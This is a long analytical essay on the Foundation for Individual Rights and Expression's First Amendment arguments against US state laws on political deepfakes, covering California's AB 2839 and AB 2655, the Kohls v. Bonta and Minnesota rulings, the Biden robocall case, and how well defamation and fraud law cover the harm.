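# FIRE's First Amendment critique of state political deepfake laws

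## FIRE, the state laws and the First Amendment rules they must meet

A political deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video, made or altered by software, that falsely shows a candidate or official saying or doing something. Since 2019, 31 US states have passed laws that ban such fakes around elections or require a label on them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, argues that most of these laws violate the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech.

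FIRE is a nonpartisan nonprofit. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), FIRE says it has defended free speech since 1999 "without regard to speakers' views", through lawsuits, public advocacy and briefs in other people's cases. Three of its staff are named on work about deepfakes: John Coleman, a legislative counsel who testifies on state bills; Ari Cohn, the lawyer on the 2026 brief; and Aaron Terr, the director of public advocacy. FIRE's lawyers have also represented NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, against a California law on the design of online services for children.

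### The laws since 2019

The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for state political deepfake laws, dates the first of them to June 2019. That month Texas enacted SB 751, which made it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, if the maker meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. California followed in October with AB 730, a civil law that barred people from distributing "materially deceptive" audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election. "Materially deceptive" is the statutory label for altered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, though the exact wording varies by state. The candidate had to show that the distributor meant to hurt the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter, and acted with actual malice, meaning knowledge that the material was false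 or reckless disregard of whether it was. The California ban exempted recordings that carried a notice of the manipulation, but the Texas law had no such exemption.

Few states followed over the next four years. Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed laws in 2023, and only five states had them when 2024 began, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) examined 319 state bills on deepfakes of every kind from 2019 to 2024 and found a surge in 2024. Montana became the 25th state with an election deepfake law in May 2025, and Maryland became the 30th a year later, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana, whose governor had vetoed two bills in 2024, enacted a law in June 2026.

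The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states with political deepfake laws in its June 2026 report, according to an AI policy scholar in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) gave the same number on November 3, the day of the midterm elections. Not all of these laws are in force. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives 31, but its total includes California and Hawaii, where courts have blocked enforcement. Federal law did not yet regulate political deepfake ads at the end of June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

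The statutes fall into bans, labelling rules and duties on platforms.

FIRE's *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* describes Minnesota's ban as a criminal law against spreading a deepfake in the run-up to an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Labelling the deepfake does not exempt the person who shares it. NCSL also lists Maryland and Texas as states with bans. MultiState adds Oregon, which NCSL's figures place among the states that require labels.

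Labelling rules are far more common, and NCSL counted 28 states with them. For instance, Wisconsin requires political ads to carry text saying that they contain AI-generated content. The details vary considerably. Most states with a time limit apply their rules for 90 days before an election, and Colorado requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the fake and when.

California's AB 2655, enacted in 2024, applied to online platforms, including search engines, with more than a million users in the state. It required them to give users a way to report materially deceptive content about candidates and some officials, to respond to each complaint within 36 hours, and, during the 120 days before an election, to remove content they verified as materially deceptive. AB 2839, which California enacted at the same time, applied to people who distributed such content. It mostly banned distribution,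 but satirists and candidates who made deepfakes of themselves could avoid the ban by adding a disclaimer.

### What the Constitution asks of such a law

The First Amendment binds the states as well as Congress, and it covers speech that people make with software. It does not protect a few narrow categories of speech, including fraud, defamation and speech that forms part of a crime. For other speech, much depends on whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies based on what the speaker says. A ban on political messages over loudspeakers is content-based because an official has to listen to the message to know whether the ban applies, while a ban on all loudspeakers after midnight is not. If a ban covers only messages that criticize the mayor, it is also viewpoint-based because it treats speech differently according to the side it takes, which courts consider a more serious fault.

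Election deepfake laws are nearly always content-based, since they single out media about candidates and voting. Some are also viewpoint-based. John Mendez, a federal trial judge in the Eastern District of California, observed in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) that AB 2839 penalized fakes likely to harm a candidate but not those that flattered one. For example, a false video of a candidate rescuing a child would have been lawful.

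Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law. The state bears the burden of proving that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored (it restricts no more speech than that purpose needs), and uses the least restrictive means available. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, the Supreme Court required the state to show an actual problem and a direct causal link between the harm and the regulation. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to accept "common sense" as proof that false political advertising changes election results. A state that passes over a less restrictive measure must also show that the measure would have failed, not just that a ban is easier.

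A law can also violate the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process by being too vague. If it does not make clear what it forbids, cautious speakers avoid lawful speech, and officials can choose whom to pursue. Courts apply the vagueness rule more strictly when a law affects speech, and Mendez found that AB 2839 was also too vague.

The compelled speech doctrine limits labelling rules. The government generally may not make people say things, whether facts or opinions. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* mentions an exception for commercial speech, under which federal regulators may require meat sellers to state the country of origin. Courts also review campaign finance disclosure rules less strictly. California asked Judge Mendez to review its satire disclaimer that way, but he applied strict scrutiny.

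The First Amendment protects many lies, and the main authority is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely announced at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime under the Stolen Valor Act. The Supreme Court struck the act down. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, reasoned that speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. Fraud and defamation are punishable because they involve more than falsity, such as a victim who loses money or reputation. Kennedy warned that a general power to punish lies would let the government list subjects on which it may prosecute false statements, and that fear of prosecution would deter some true statements. He thought the remedy for Alvarez's lie was true speech, since anyone could check his claim and publicly correct it.

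Only four justices joined the plurality opinion in *Alvarez*, though FIRE tends not to mention this in its texts. Justices Breyer and Kagan supplied the other two votes on narrower grounds. They applied a milder test than strict scrutiny and objected that the act reached lies told at home or among friends, where little harm follows. Breyer thought a more finely tailored statute could survive. He also recognized that a political lie may change how people vote, but warned that prosecuting someone for one is especially dangerous because the prosecution may change the result too. *Alvarez* therefore doesn't settle whether every deepfake law is constitutional, but it does rule out the simplest defence of them, that a deliberate fake has no protection because it is a lie. The choice of test did not matter for AB 2839, because California agreed that its restriction had to meet strict scrutiny.

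### *Kohls v. Bonta*

The case that FIRE cites most began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. In the video, which Kohls labelled as parody, an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it, and California Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and promised a law against such videos. On September 17 Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page published by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

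On October 2, 2024, Mendez issued a preliminary injunction that stopped California from enforcing all of AB 2839 except one provision on audio while the case proceeded. The judge wrote that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. California did not appeal. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the lawyer and humorist Kelly Chang Rickert, Musk's company X Corp. and the video platform Rumble filed their own challenges, which the court combined with Kohls's. The state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 until the judge ruled.

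Mendez ruled on the two laws separately and on different grounds. His August 20, 2025 order on AB 2655 rests on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Section 230 bars anyone from treating a platform as the publisher of another person's words, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 and permanently barred California from enforcing the state law against X Corp. and Rumble, so he did not rule on the companies' First Amendment claims.

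The August 29 ruling on AB 2839 was about free speech. Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections, but he held that the state had failed to use the least restrictive means and that the law was unconstitutional both in general and as applied to the plaintiffs' satire. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) reports that the court "struck down" the statute. That is a fair summary of the reasoning, but the order is narrower. It forbids Bonta, the secretary of state and those acting with them to enforce AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs". Anyone else in California who posts a deepfake can cite the opinion as persuasive authority, but the injunction doesn't protect them. The order also doesn't bind private people, although AB 2839 allows any recipient of a deceptive video to sue. Mendez did not explain why he limited the order to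 the plaintiffs. Two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had ruled that federal judges generally may not extend injunctions to people outside the case.

California appealed the AB 2655 ruling to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025 (No. 25-6138). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Bonta asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate the law. The briefs on the other side, including FIRE's, argue that it should stay blocked. California appears not to have appealed the AB 2839 ruling. In August 2026, the latest entry on the case page of Kohls's lawyers was their answering brief of March 11, and the page listed no oral argument or decision.

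The main dispute is over what it means to treat a platform as a publisher. California argues that AB 2655 gives platforms no choice about the content it covers, so they exercise no publisher's judgment for the state to punish. It compares the law to a ban on bookstores knowingly selling child sexual abuse material. FIRE and TechFreedom answer that deciding whether to remove a post is what publishers do, and that a state cannot take away that choice and then claim platforms never had it. They add that the First Amendment does not protect child sexual abuse material, and that federal courts have applied Section 230 even to state laws against illegal content on platforms. FIRE has the stronger argument on this point. The Ninth Circuit held in *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) that Section 230 immunity covers any decision about whether to exclude what third parties want to post, and AB 2655 dictates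 that decision.

But a victory of this kind would do little for FIRE's wider case. Like Mendez, the Ninth Circuit could rely on Section 230 alone and not rule on the First Amendment. Upholding the order that way would not weaken Minnesota's ban or Wisconsin's label requirement. That may be why the brief also argues at length that AB 2655 fails strict scrutiny.

### FIRE's case, from Sacramento to Vermont

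FIRE's main texts on the subject run from September 2024 to March 2026. In *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, Terr responded to AB 2839, pointing out that a person who shared a fake to expose it might break the law. The group's explainer on deepfakes, last updated on October 11, 2024, a week after the first injunction, set out its general position. Coleman testified in Vermont on January 28, 2025. FIRE then published a survey of that year's bills and a preview of the 2026 sessions. In a *New York Post* article on February 21, 2026, Coleman opposed a proposal by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. FIRE's Ninth Circuit brief of March 18, 2026 is the latest and most detailed of these texts.

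The 2025 survey named 15 election bills in 14 states. According to Public Citizen's list, Montana and Vermont enacted theirs, Virginia's governor vetoed one, and at least nine failed. Bills fail for many reasons, so these outcomes are weak evidence of FIRE's influence. Maryland, where one of the bills failed, passed a ban the next year.

The Vermont testimony is the most useful guide to how FIRE reads a bill. S.23 covered "synthetic media", meaning digitally created or manipulated images, audio and video that gave a realistic but false representation of a candidate. It applied to anyone who distributed such media and knew, or should have known, that it was deceptive. In *FIRE Testimony in Opposition to S 23*, Coleman first told the committee that the state had to prove a real problem, and that deepfakes did not appear to have played a meaningful part in any election cycle since 2020. He objected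 to the bill's mandatory label as compelled speech, and added that someone who merely reposts a video they came across may lack the technical means to label it. He also argued that, as the bill was worded, a candidate could use it against a voter who had shared a viral meme, or against a rival's mailer that paired a real quotation with an unflattering picture.

The Vermont Senate committee's papers on S.23 for January 16, 2026 include the AB 2839 decision, Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, but Vermont still enacted the bill two months later.

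FIRE's 2026 preview starts with whether existing law already deals with the harm, a question Coleman raised last. FIRE accepts a new law where there is a real gap, provided the law is narrow, precise and directed at conduct. But Coleman told the committee that a candidate injured by a fake can already sue for defamation, and if that remedy works, a special law for deepfakes would add very little.

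## Do defamation and fraud law already cover the harm?

FIRE regards deepfakes as a new way to commit old wrongs. It wrote in its 2026 preview, "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard," reasoning that the person who commits the unlawful act is liable, not the tool.

Coleman gave Vermont's senators two reasons to prefer laws that do not single out a technology. A deepfake statute that repeats defamation law leaves people unsure which rule governs them, so they say less. A statute written around today's software also goes out of date quickly. Neither reason is very strong by itself, since legislatures often add specific laws to general ones and can amend them later.

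The argument is stronger under strict scrutiny. If existing law would protect elections while restricting less speech, the new law is not the least restrictive means. Judge Mendez cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that this failure is enough to invalidate a statute. FIRE accepts narrow legislation where existing law leaves a real gap, so its argument depends heavily on whether such a gap exists.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

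Coleman took the elements of defamation from *Lent v. Huntoon*, a 1983 Vermont case. The plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false statement about them that damages their reputation, communicated it to at least one other person, and was at least negligent in doing so. The defendant must have had no privilege, such as the one that protects witnesses in court. The plaintiff must also prove actual harm and, unless the statement is of an especially damaging kind, a specific financial loss.

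A candidate must also prove actual malice, which Coleman's list omits, so negligence is not enough. In its 2025 survey, FIRE described the required state of mind as an intent to harm someone's reputation. That is not quite right, because actual malice concerns what the speaker knew about the truth, not spite. The ACLU of Connecticut cited the requirement in arguing against a deepfake bill in March 2026, Inside Investigator reported. Actual malice is usually the hardest part of a politician's case, but it should be easier to prove against the maker of a deepfake, who knows that the event never happened.

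The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the federal communications regulator, lists five elements of fraud: (1) a false representation (2) about a material fact, (3) made with knowledge that it is false and (4) with intent to deceive, (5) on which the victim acts. In *AI and the Future of our Elections*, Senate testimony given before he joined FIRE's side of the 2026 brief, Cohn (2023) adds that the victim must suffer actual injury. In an ordinary civil suit, that means losing money. A voter who backs the wrong candidate because of a fake has relied on it, but has no financial loss to sue over.

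### Ruinous fakes and flattering ones

California's legislature listed a false image of a candidate accepting a bribe as one of the dangers. Suppose a rival's aide makes one and posts it. The image shows the candidate committing a crime, other people see it, and the aide knows it is false. If the candidate can show harm, this is a good defamation case and the one that best fits FIRE's argument.

The remedy is slow, however. American courts rarely order people to take speech down before a trial has found it defamatory, and a trial can outlast a campaign, so the candidate may win damages after losing the election. If the maker is anonymous or abroad, there may be nobody to sue, although a deepfake law would have the same problem.

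Suppose a campaign fakes a video of its own candidate pulling a child from a river. A defamation claim would fail because the video damages nobody's reputation. Donors who gave money because of it might have a fraud claim, but voters would not. Massachusetts defended a law against false statements about candidates by arguing that the law covered only fraud and defamation. As Cohn told the senators, the state's highest court rejected that argument in *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015), partly because the law also covered candidates' false boasts about themselves.

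AB 2839 did not cover flattering fakes either. As written, Vermont's S.23 was broader, because its definition included media intended to influence an election or deceive a voter. Coleman objected that a candidate could let a flattering meme circulate even if it misled people. He is right about candidates, but by his own account state prosecutors could also enforce the bill.

### The New Hampshire robocall

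The best-known American case involved lies about voting. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling firm placed 9,581 calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told potential voters to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. He had the calls display the number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer later testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI.

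Defamation law fits this case badly. The call put words in Biden's mouth, but those words would not obviously disgrace him. Fraud law fits better. The FCC found the first four elements of fraud, concluding that Kramer falsely conveyed that Biden was speaking and that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November, knew that both were untrue, and meant to deceive. The FCC did not need to show reliance, because the Truth in Caller ID Act punishes anyone who falsifies a caller's number with intent to defraud or cause harm. Voters suing for fraud would have had to show reliance, and the three who took Kramer to court had recognized the fake and voted anyway.

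The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the offence was serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had settled for $1 million the month before.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of the state's charges, which were 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, described a defence that had little to do with AI. Kramer argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a meaningless straw poll. His lawyers added that the message never used Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

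The three voters and the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, did better in a civil suit, where the burden of proof is lower. The *Report and Recommendation* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire found Kramer liable under four laws. The Voting Rights Act forbids attempts to intimidate or coerce voters, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Two New Hampshire statutes require recorded political messages to name their sponsor and forbid callers from misrepresenting the origin of a political call. On November 21, 2025, the court ordered Kramer to pay each voter $7,500 and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. He told reporters he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

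The judgment is a weak precedent, although the League of Women Voters called it a "critical" one. Kramer never appeared, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under the Voting Rights Act's intimidation clause.

Four months before the calls, Cohn had told the Senate that existing laws would appear to cover lies about voting procedure, whether or not AI produced them. Kramer's case partly supports him, since neither the FCC nor the voters needed a deepfake statute. But the laws that worked were not defamation or fraud laws, and most were specific to one technology, the telephone. If Kramer had posted the same recording on social media, the rules on caller ID, artificial voices and call origin would not have applied. The plaintiffs would have depended mainly on the Voting Rights Act and on a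 theory that a misleading message can count as intimidation. One of the New Hampshire statutes also compels disclosure, a kind of law FIRE generally distrusts.

### A parody without its label

Musk's repost of Kohls's Harris video did not mention that it was a parody. Under defamation law, the test in such cases is whether a reasonable viewer could take the material as stating actual facts, so it is not enough that some people were fooled. The California Attorney General's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argued that AB 2839 made the same distinction and therefore spared most satire.

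Under that test, Harris would probably lose a suit against Kohls, because few reasonable viewers would believe that a candidate had called herself a "diversity hire" in her own advertisement. The repost is a closer case, and California argued that voters who saw it were not expressly told it was a joke. Harris would still have to prove actual malice. Section 230 would be another obstacle, since it protects users as well as platforms. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), New Hampshire's Supreme Court applied it to people who retweet other people's posts. A fraud claim would fail against a parodist who expects the audience to get the joke.

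Existing law mostly leaves parodists alone, which FIRE would count as a success. AB 2839, by contrast, applied to the plaintiffs' parody videos unless they carried the state's disclaimer, because, as Mendez found, ordinary people had mistaken the videos for real ones.

### North Dakota's ban without harm

Defamation and fraud both require an injury, but the offense proposed in North Dakota's HB 1320, a failed bill that FIRE opposed, did not. The bill would have made it a misdemeanor to intentionally produce, possess or distribute a deepfake without the consent of the person shown. It defined a deepfake as digitally altered or AI-made media that included a person's voice or image and deceptively depicted something that had not happened.

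The bill would not have required prosecutors to prove that anyone lost money or reputation, or even that the maker intended harm. It would have criminalized the fake bribe and the Biden recording, but also a fan's unauthorized video of the river rescue. Someone who knowingly kept a copy on a phone could have been guilty too. The bill also would have applied outside elections. A ban like this could threaten deepfakes that FIRE considers valuable, such as a museum's recreation of Salvador Dalí and a TikTok account that satirizes Tom Cruise.

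FIRE compared HB 1320 to a law against painting a realistic picture of a busy park without everyone's consent. The comparison goes too far, because the bill covered only deceptive depictions and might not have applied to an obvious parody. HB 1320 is also an extreme example. Besides a deceptive image, California's AB 2839 required a likely harm, and Vermont's S.23 required an intent to injure, influence or deceive.

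### What the two torts leave out

California's best reply is that neither tort protects deceived voters. Defamation law compensates the candidate, usually after the election, and does nothing for voters who acted on a lie. The California Attorney General told the court that existing claims were especially inadequate for fakes that undermine confidence in an election without harming a candidate's reputation, such as a fake recording of an official saying that the voting machines are insecure. If a fake appears close to election day, voters may not learn of the deception before they vote. The state also argued that tricking voters is a kind of fraud, and that the votes a rival gains by spreading a fake are a material benefit.

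Mendez rejected the comparison with tort law for three reasons. First, AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it counted damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects", which is much vaguer than damage to reputation. Second, the law did not require anyone to rely on the fake or be injured by it. California answered that it was targeting lies meant to manipulate voters, but Mendez held that under *Alvarez* an intent to deceive is not enough. Third, and most important to Mendez, almost anyone who received a fake could sue, whereas only the injured person can sue for defamation.

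In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), EPIC supported the state and compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. But it conceded, as Mendez noted, that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

These are good reasons to think AB 2839 was more than defamation or fraud law in a new form, but they do not show that the older law is sufficient. Mendez listed privacy torts, copyright and defamation as existing remedies and described them as help for people whose reputations suffer, which does not answer California's point about voters.

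Mendez suggested three narrower laws that might survive. A state could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could ban demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had actually harmed them. He did not rule on any of these.

The third would add little to defamation law. The second is the most useful, because it could cover a social media post that the telephone laws miss, and Cohn accepts in his testimony that states may punish knowing lies about voting procedure. Even this law might not have caught Kramer easily. His script told voters that their vote "makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". A defence lawyer could present that as bad political advice, since the script never stated outright that people who voted in the primary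 could not vote in November.

None of these laws would cover some other fakes. One example is a video, released the night before an election, in which a candidate appears to quit the race. It could make her lose, but quitting is not disgraceful and the video gives no false voting instructions. The laws also wouldn't cover the river rescue or a fake in which a candidate endorses a lawful policy that her supporters dislike.

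FIRE is right that existing law covers the harm to a candidate whose reputation a fake destroys, provided that damages after the election count as a sufficient remedy. It is mostly right about lies on voting procedure, where a narrow statute could cover what the telephone laws do not. Existing law does not protect voters from being deceived about the candidates themselves, and FIRE is wrong if it means otherwise. This part of the gap is the hardest for a state to close, because it consists of political lies that injure no identifiable person, and *Alvarez* makes courts wary of punishing those.

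## What does the wording of a bill reach?

To protect voters from deception, a state has to define which fakes it bans. FIRE argues that these definitions are vague and that they forbid too much, often without separating the two objections. A ban on "unfair" pictures of candidates would be vague, for example, while a ban on all pictures of candidates would be clear but far too broad.

FIRE's article on Virginia's SB 775 objects to both the bill's reach and its vagueness, and gives an example of each. In the first, a Virginian sees a fake of a candidate on Facebook, knows it is fake, finds it funny and reposts it without a disclaimer. Within 90 days of an election, that could mean up to a year in jail. The bill clearly covers this repost, so the objection is to its reach. In the second, a journalist shows a fake in a news story and warns viewers about it, but the candidate sues because the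 warning was not easy enough to understand. This objection is about vagueness, since the journalist cannot know in advance how plain the warning must be.

### Six texts compared

The table lists the main terms of six laws and bills. The California row is based on the statute and Judge Mendez's order. The Minnesota row mostly follows the text that a federal appeals court quoted in 2026, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces. The Vermont row describes the bill around the time of Coleman's testimony, and its period and satire entries come from a supporter's presentation, *In Support of S. 23*. The Texas and Virginia wording comes from FIRE's accounts, including *Texas legislators file unconstitutional bills to prohibit use of AI*. A dash marks a point that FIRE does not cover.

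| Law or bill | Media | State of mind | Harm or purpose | Period | Who can act | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Digitally made or altered audio or visuals that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person | Knowing, with malice | "Reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in the outcome | 120 days before an election, and 60 days after it for some content | The state and any recipient | Exempt with a label |
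| Minnesota § 609.771 | Media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it | Knows or reasonably should know it is a deepfake | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before an election; 2024 changes added periods tied to party conventions and absentee voting | Prosecutors; the person shown or an injured candidate can seek an injunction | No exemption |
| Texas HB 556 | Pictures, audio, video or text made or changed with AI "or other computer software" | Intent to deceive | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 30 days | Prosecutors | — |
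| Texas SB 228 | Political ads with realistic but false AI-altered media of a politician | Knowing | Alteration meant to cause harm | — | Prosecutors | — |
| Virginia SB 775 | Realistic AI-made media of a candidate | Knew or should have known it was "deceptive or misleading" | Purpose of influencing an election | Any time for civil penalties, 90 days for jail | Prosecutors and the candidate | — |
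| Vermont S.23 | Digitally made or altered media that gives a realistic but false picture of a candidate | Knew or should have known it was deceptive | Intent to injure a candidate's reputation, influence the outcome or deceive a voter | 90 days | Prosecutors and candidates | Exempt |

Three of the six bills became law. California cannot enforce AB 2839 against Kohls and the other plaintiffs, Minnesota's law is in force, and Vermont enacted S.23 in March 2026. Neither Texas bill passed in the 2025 session, and Virginia's governor vetoed its bill.

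"Should have known" is a negligence standard. It covers a person who honestly took a fake for a real recording, if a more careful person would have noticed. The Vermont presentation to legislators described the bill as covering only people who knowingly circulate a deepfake, not those who repost one unknowingly. But the text that Coleman quoted also covered people who should have known, so FIRE's worry about ordinary people who share memes is well founded on this point.

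### What the vagueness ruling was about

Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found AB 2839 vague because of how it described harm. He singled out the tests of whether a fake was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects" and whether it was likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in an election's result. Both, he wrote, depend on value judgments. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please her base and drive away other voters, so nobody can say in advance whether it harms her prospects.

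At oral argument, California's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that started the case. Mendez treated this as a sign that the law's scope was too uncertain.

It was a damaging moment for the state, but it does not show that "materially deceptive" is vague, and Mendez never held that it was. Earlier in the same order, he applied the definition himself and concluded that the law covered videos by Kohls and The Babylon Bee because AI copies of politicians' voices made the videos appear authentic. That is hard to reconcile with his later statement that the Harris video did not fit neatly inside or outside the law. California was also inconsistent, arguing first that a voter could have taken the video for real and later that parody does not purport to be an authentic record.

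Defenders of these laws can reply that courts routinely apply reasonable-person tests, for instance in negligence and defamation cases, and that a test is not vague just because some cases are hard. This is a good answer for definitions like California's. It does not work for HB 556, which, as FIRE describes it, had no such test and relied on an "intent to deceive". FIRE fairly asks whether, under that bill, a campaign deceives people when its software sends thousands of messages that look as if the candidate wrote each one personally.

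FIRE's other main example is weaker. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House using an AI copy of her own voice, and FIRE suggests that HB 556 could have made it a crime to use the same voice in a campaign ad. But a candidate who openly uses a synthetic voice because she is ill has no obvious intent to deceive. FIRE also says that SB 228 could prohibit all of FIRE's examples of helpful AI, which include sharpening a picture's pixels. This is very unlikely, because SB 228 covered only alterations that were meant to cause harm and that left a "fundamentally different" impression.

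### Minnesota's courts and the same video

Minnesota's law carries heavier penalties than California's. Violators can face up to five years in prison, and state or local candidates who violate it forfeit the nomination or office. Kohls challenged the law in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a state representative who had shared Musk's unlabelled repost of the Harris video. Judge Laura Provinzino denied their request for a preliminary injunction on January 10, 2025, and the Eighth Circuit also ruled against them on February 9, 2026.

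The Eighth Circuit held that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not threaten him. He had labelled his videos as parody, so a reasonable person would not believe they showed real speech, as the statute's definition of a deepfake requires. Franson had standing because her repost carried no label. But she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for, and the court considered this enough reason to refuse her an injunction.

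In *Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, Schulman, Bednarz and colleagues (2026) objected that the judges had invented an exception to the statute. The statute exempts neither parody nor media with disclaimers, and the word "parody" appeared in the video's YouTube title, not in the video itself. They also argued that a speaker need only meet the Supreme Court's test of showing that a law "arguably" covers the speech.

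The ruling helps both sides of the dispute over wording. Minnesota can point out that an appeals court applied the reasonable-person test to a contested video without difficulty and read it narrowly. FIRE can point out that Mendez, using a similar test, had found that Kohls's videos were covered. Under the Minnesota reading, the same recording is also lawful when Kohls posts it and arguably a crime when Franson does. A satirist can label the original post but can't control what happens when other people share it.

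The court denied rehearing, and the case is on hold because it may be coordinated with a challenge by X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). X Corp. sued in 2025, and internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that the court paused the company's constitutional claims while Kohls's appeal was pending. That December, Provinzino rejected the company's Section 230 claim. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with intent to influence an election. X has since amended its complaint, and the state has asked her to dismiss it, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

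None of these rulings decides whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. But they show that challengers can lose on other grounds, leaving the law in force. Coleman's Vermont testimony cited the California injunction but not Provinzino's denial of an injunction 18 days earlier.

### *Ex parte Stafford* and the intent to influence

Minnesota's law and HB 556 both require an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. FIRE argues that this requirement narrows a law's reach very little, citing *Ex parte Stafford*, a 2024 decision of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court. John Stafford, a Democratic activist, sent text messages that appeared to come from conservative or Republican campaigns in order to expose the politics of candidates in nonpartisan local races. Prosecutors charged him under Texas's "True Source" law, which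 made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign communication with the same intent that Minnesota's law and HB 556 require.

The court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the Texas law. By FIRE's account, the court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but found that the law covered parody, neutral and accurate statements, and messages merely "related" to a campaign. The court also said it is hard to imagine political speech that would not influence an election.

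That observation applies to deepfake laws too, because nearly everyone who posts about politics intends to influence an election. A state therefore cannot rely on that intent to separate fraud from ordinary campaigning. The rest of the decision applies less well. The True Source law applied even if every word of a message was true, as long as the sender was disguised. Minnesota's law applies only to realistic depictions of speech or conduct that did not happen, which excludes most of the harmless speech that troubled the Texas court. A cloned voice also entirely misrepresents who is speaking, so it resembles the cases in which the True Source law was easiest to defend. HB 556 covered text and any computer software, so it is much closer to the law in *Stafford*.

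### True quotations, small harms and 120 days

In its 2026 brief on AB 2655, the California law for platforms, FIRE makes three arguments about scope. In all three, it accepts that the law's terms are clear enough to apply but objects to what they cover.

The best of the three concerns true statements. A campaign can make a deepfake of a candidate reading aloud something she really wrote. FIRE and TechFreedom cite a March 2026 attack ad by Senate Republicans that did this with the words of James Talarico, a Texas Democrat. AB 2655's test is whether a recording would falsely appear authentic and is likely to harm the candidate, not whether its message is true. The law is therefore more likely to apply if the quotation is damaging, even though the damage comes from the candidate's own words. California could answer that someone who published the words did "say" them, or that a fake performance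 adds its own tone and setting. But platforms with 36 hours to respond to a complaint would have little reason to consider these distinctions.

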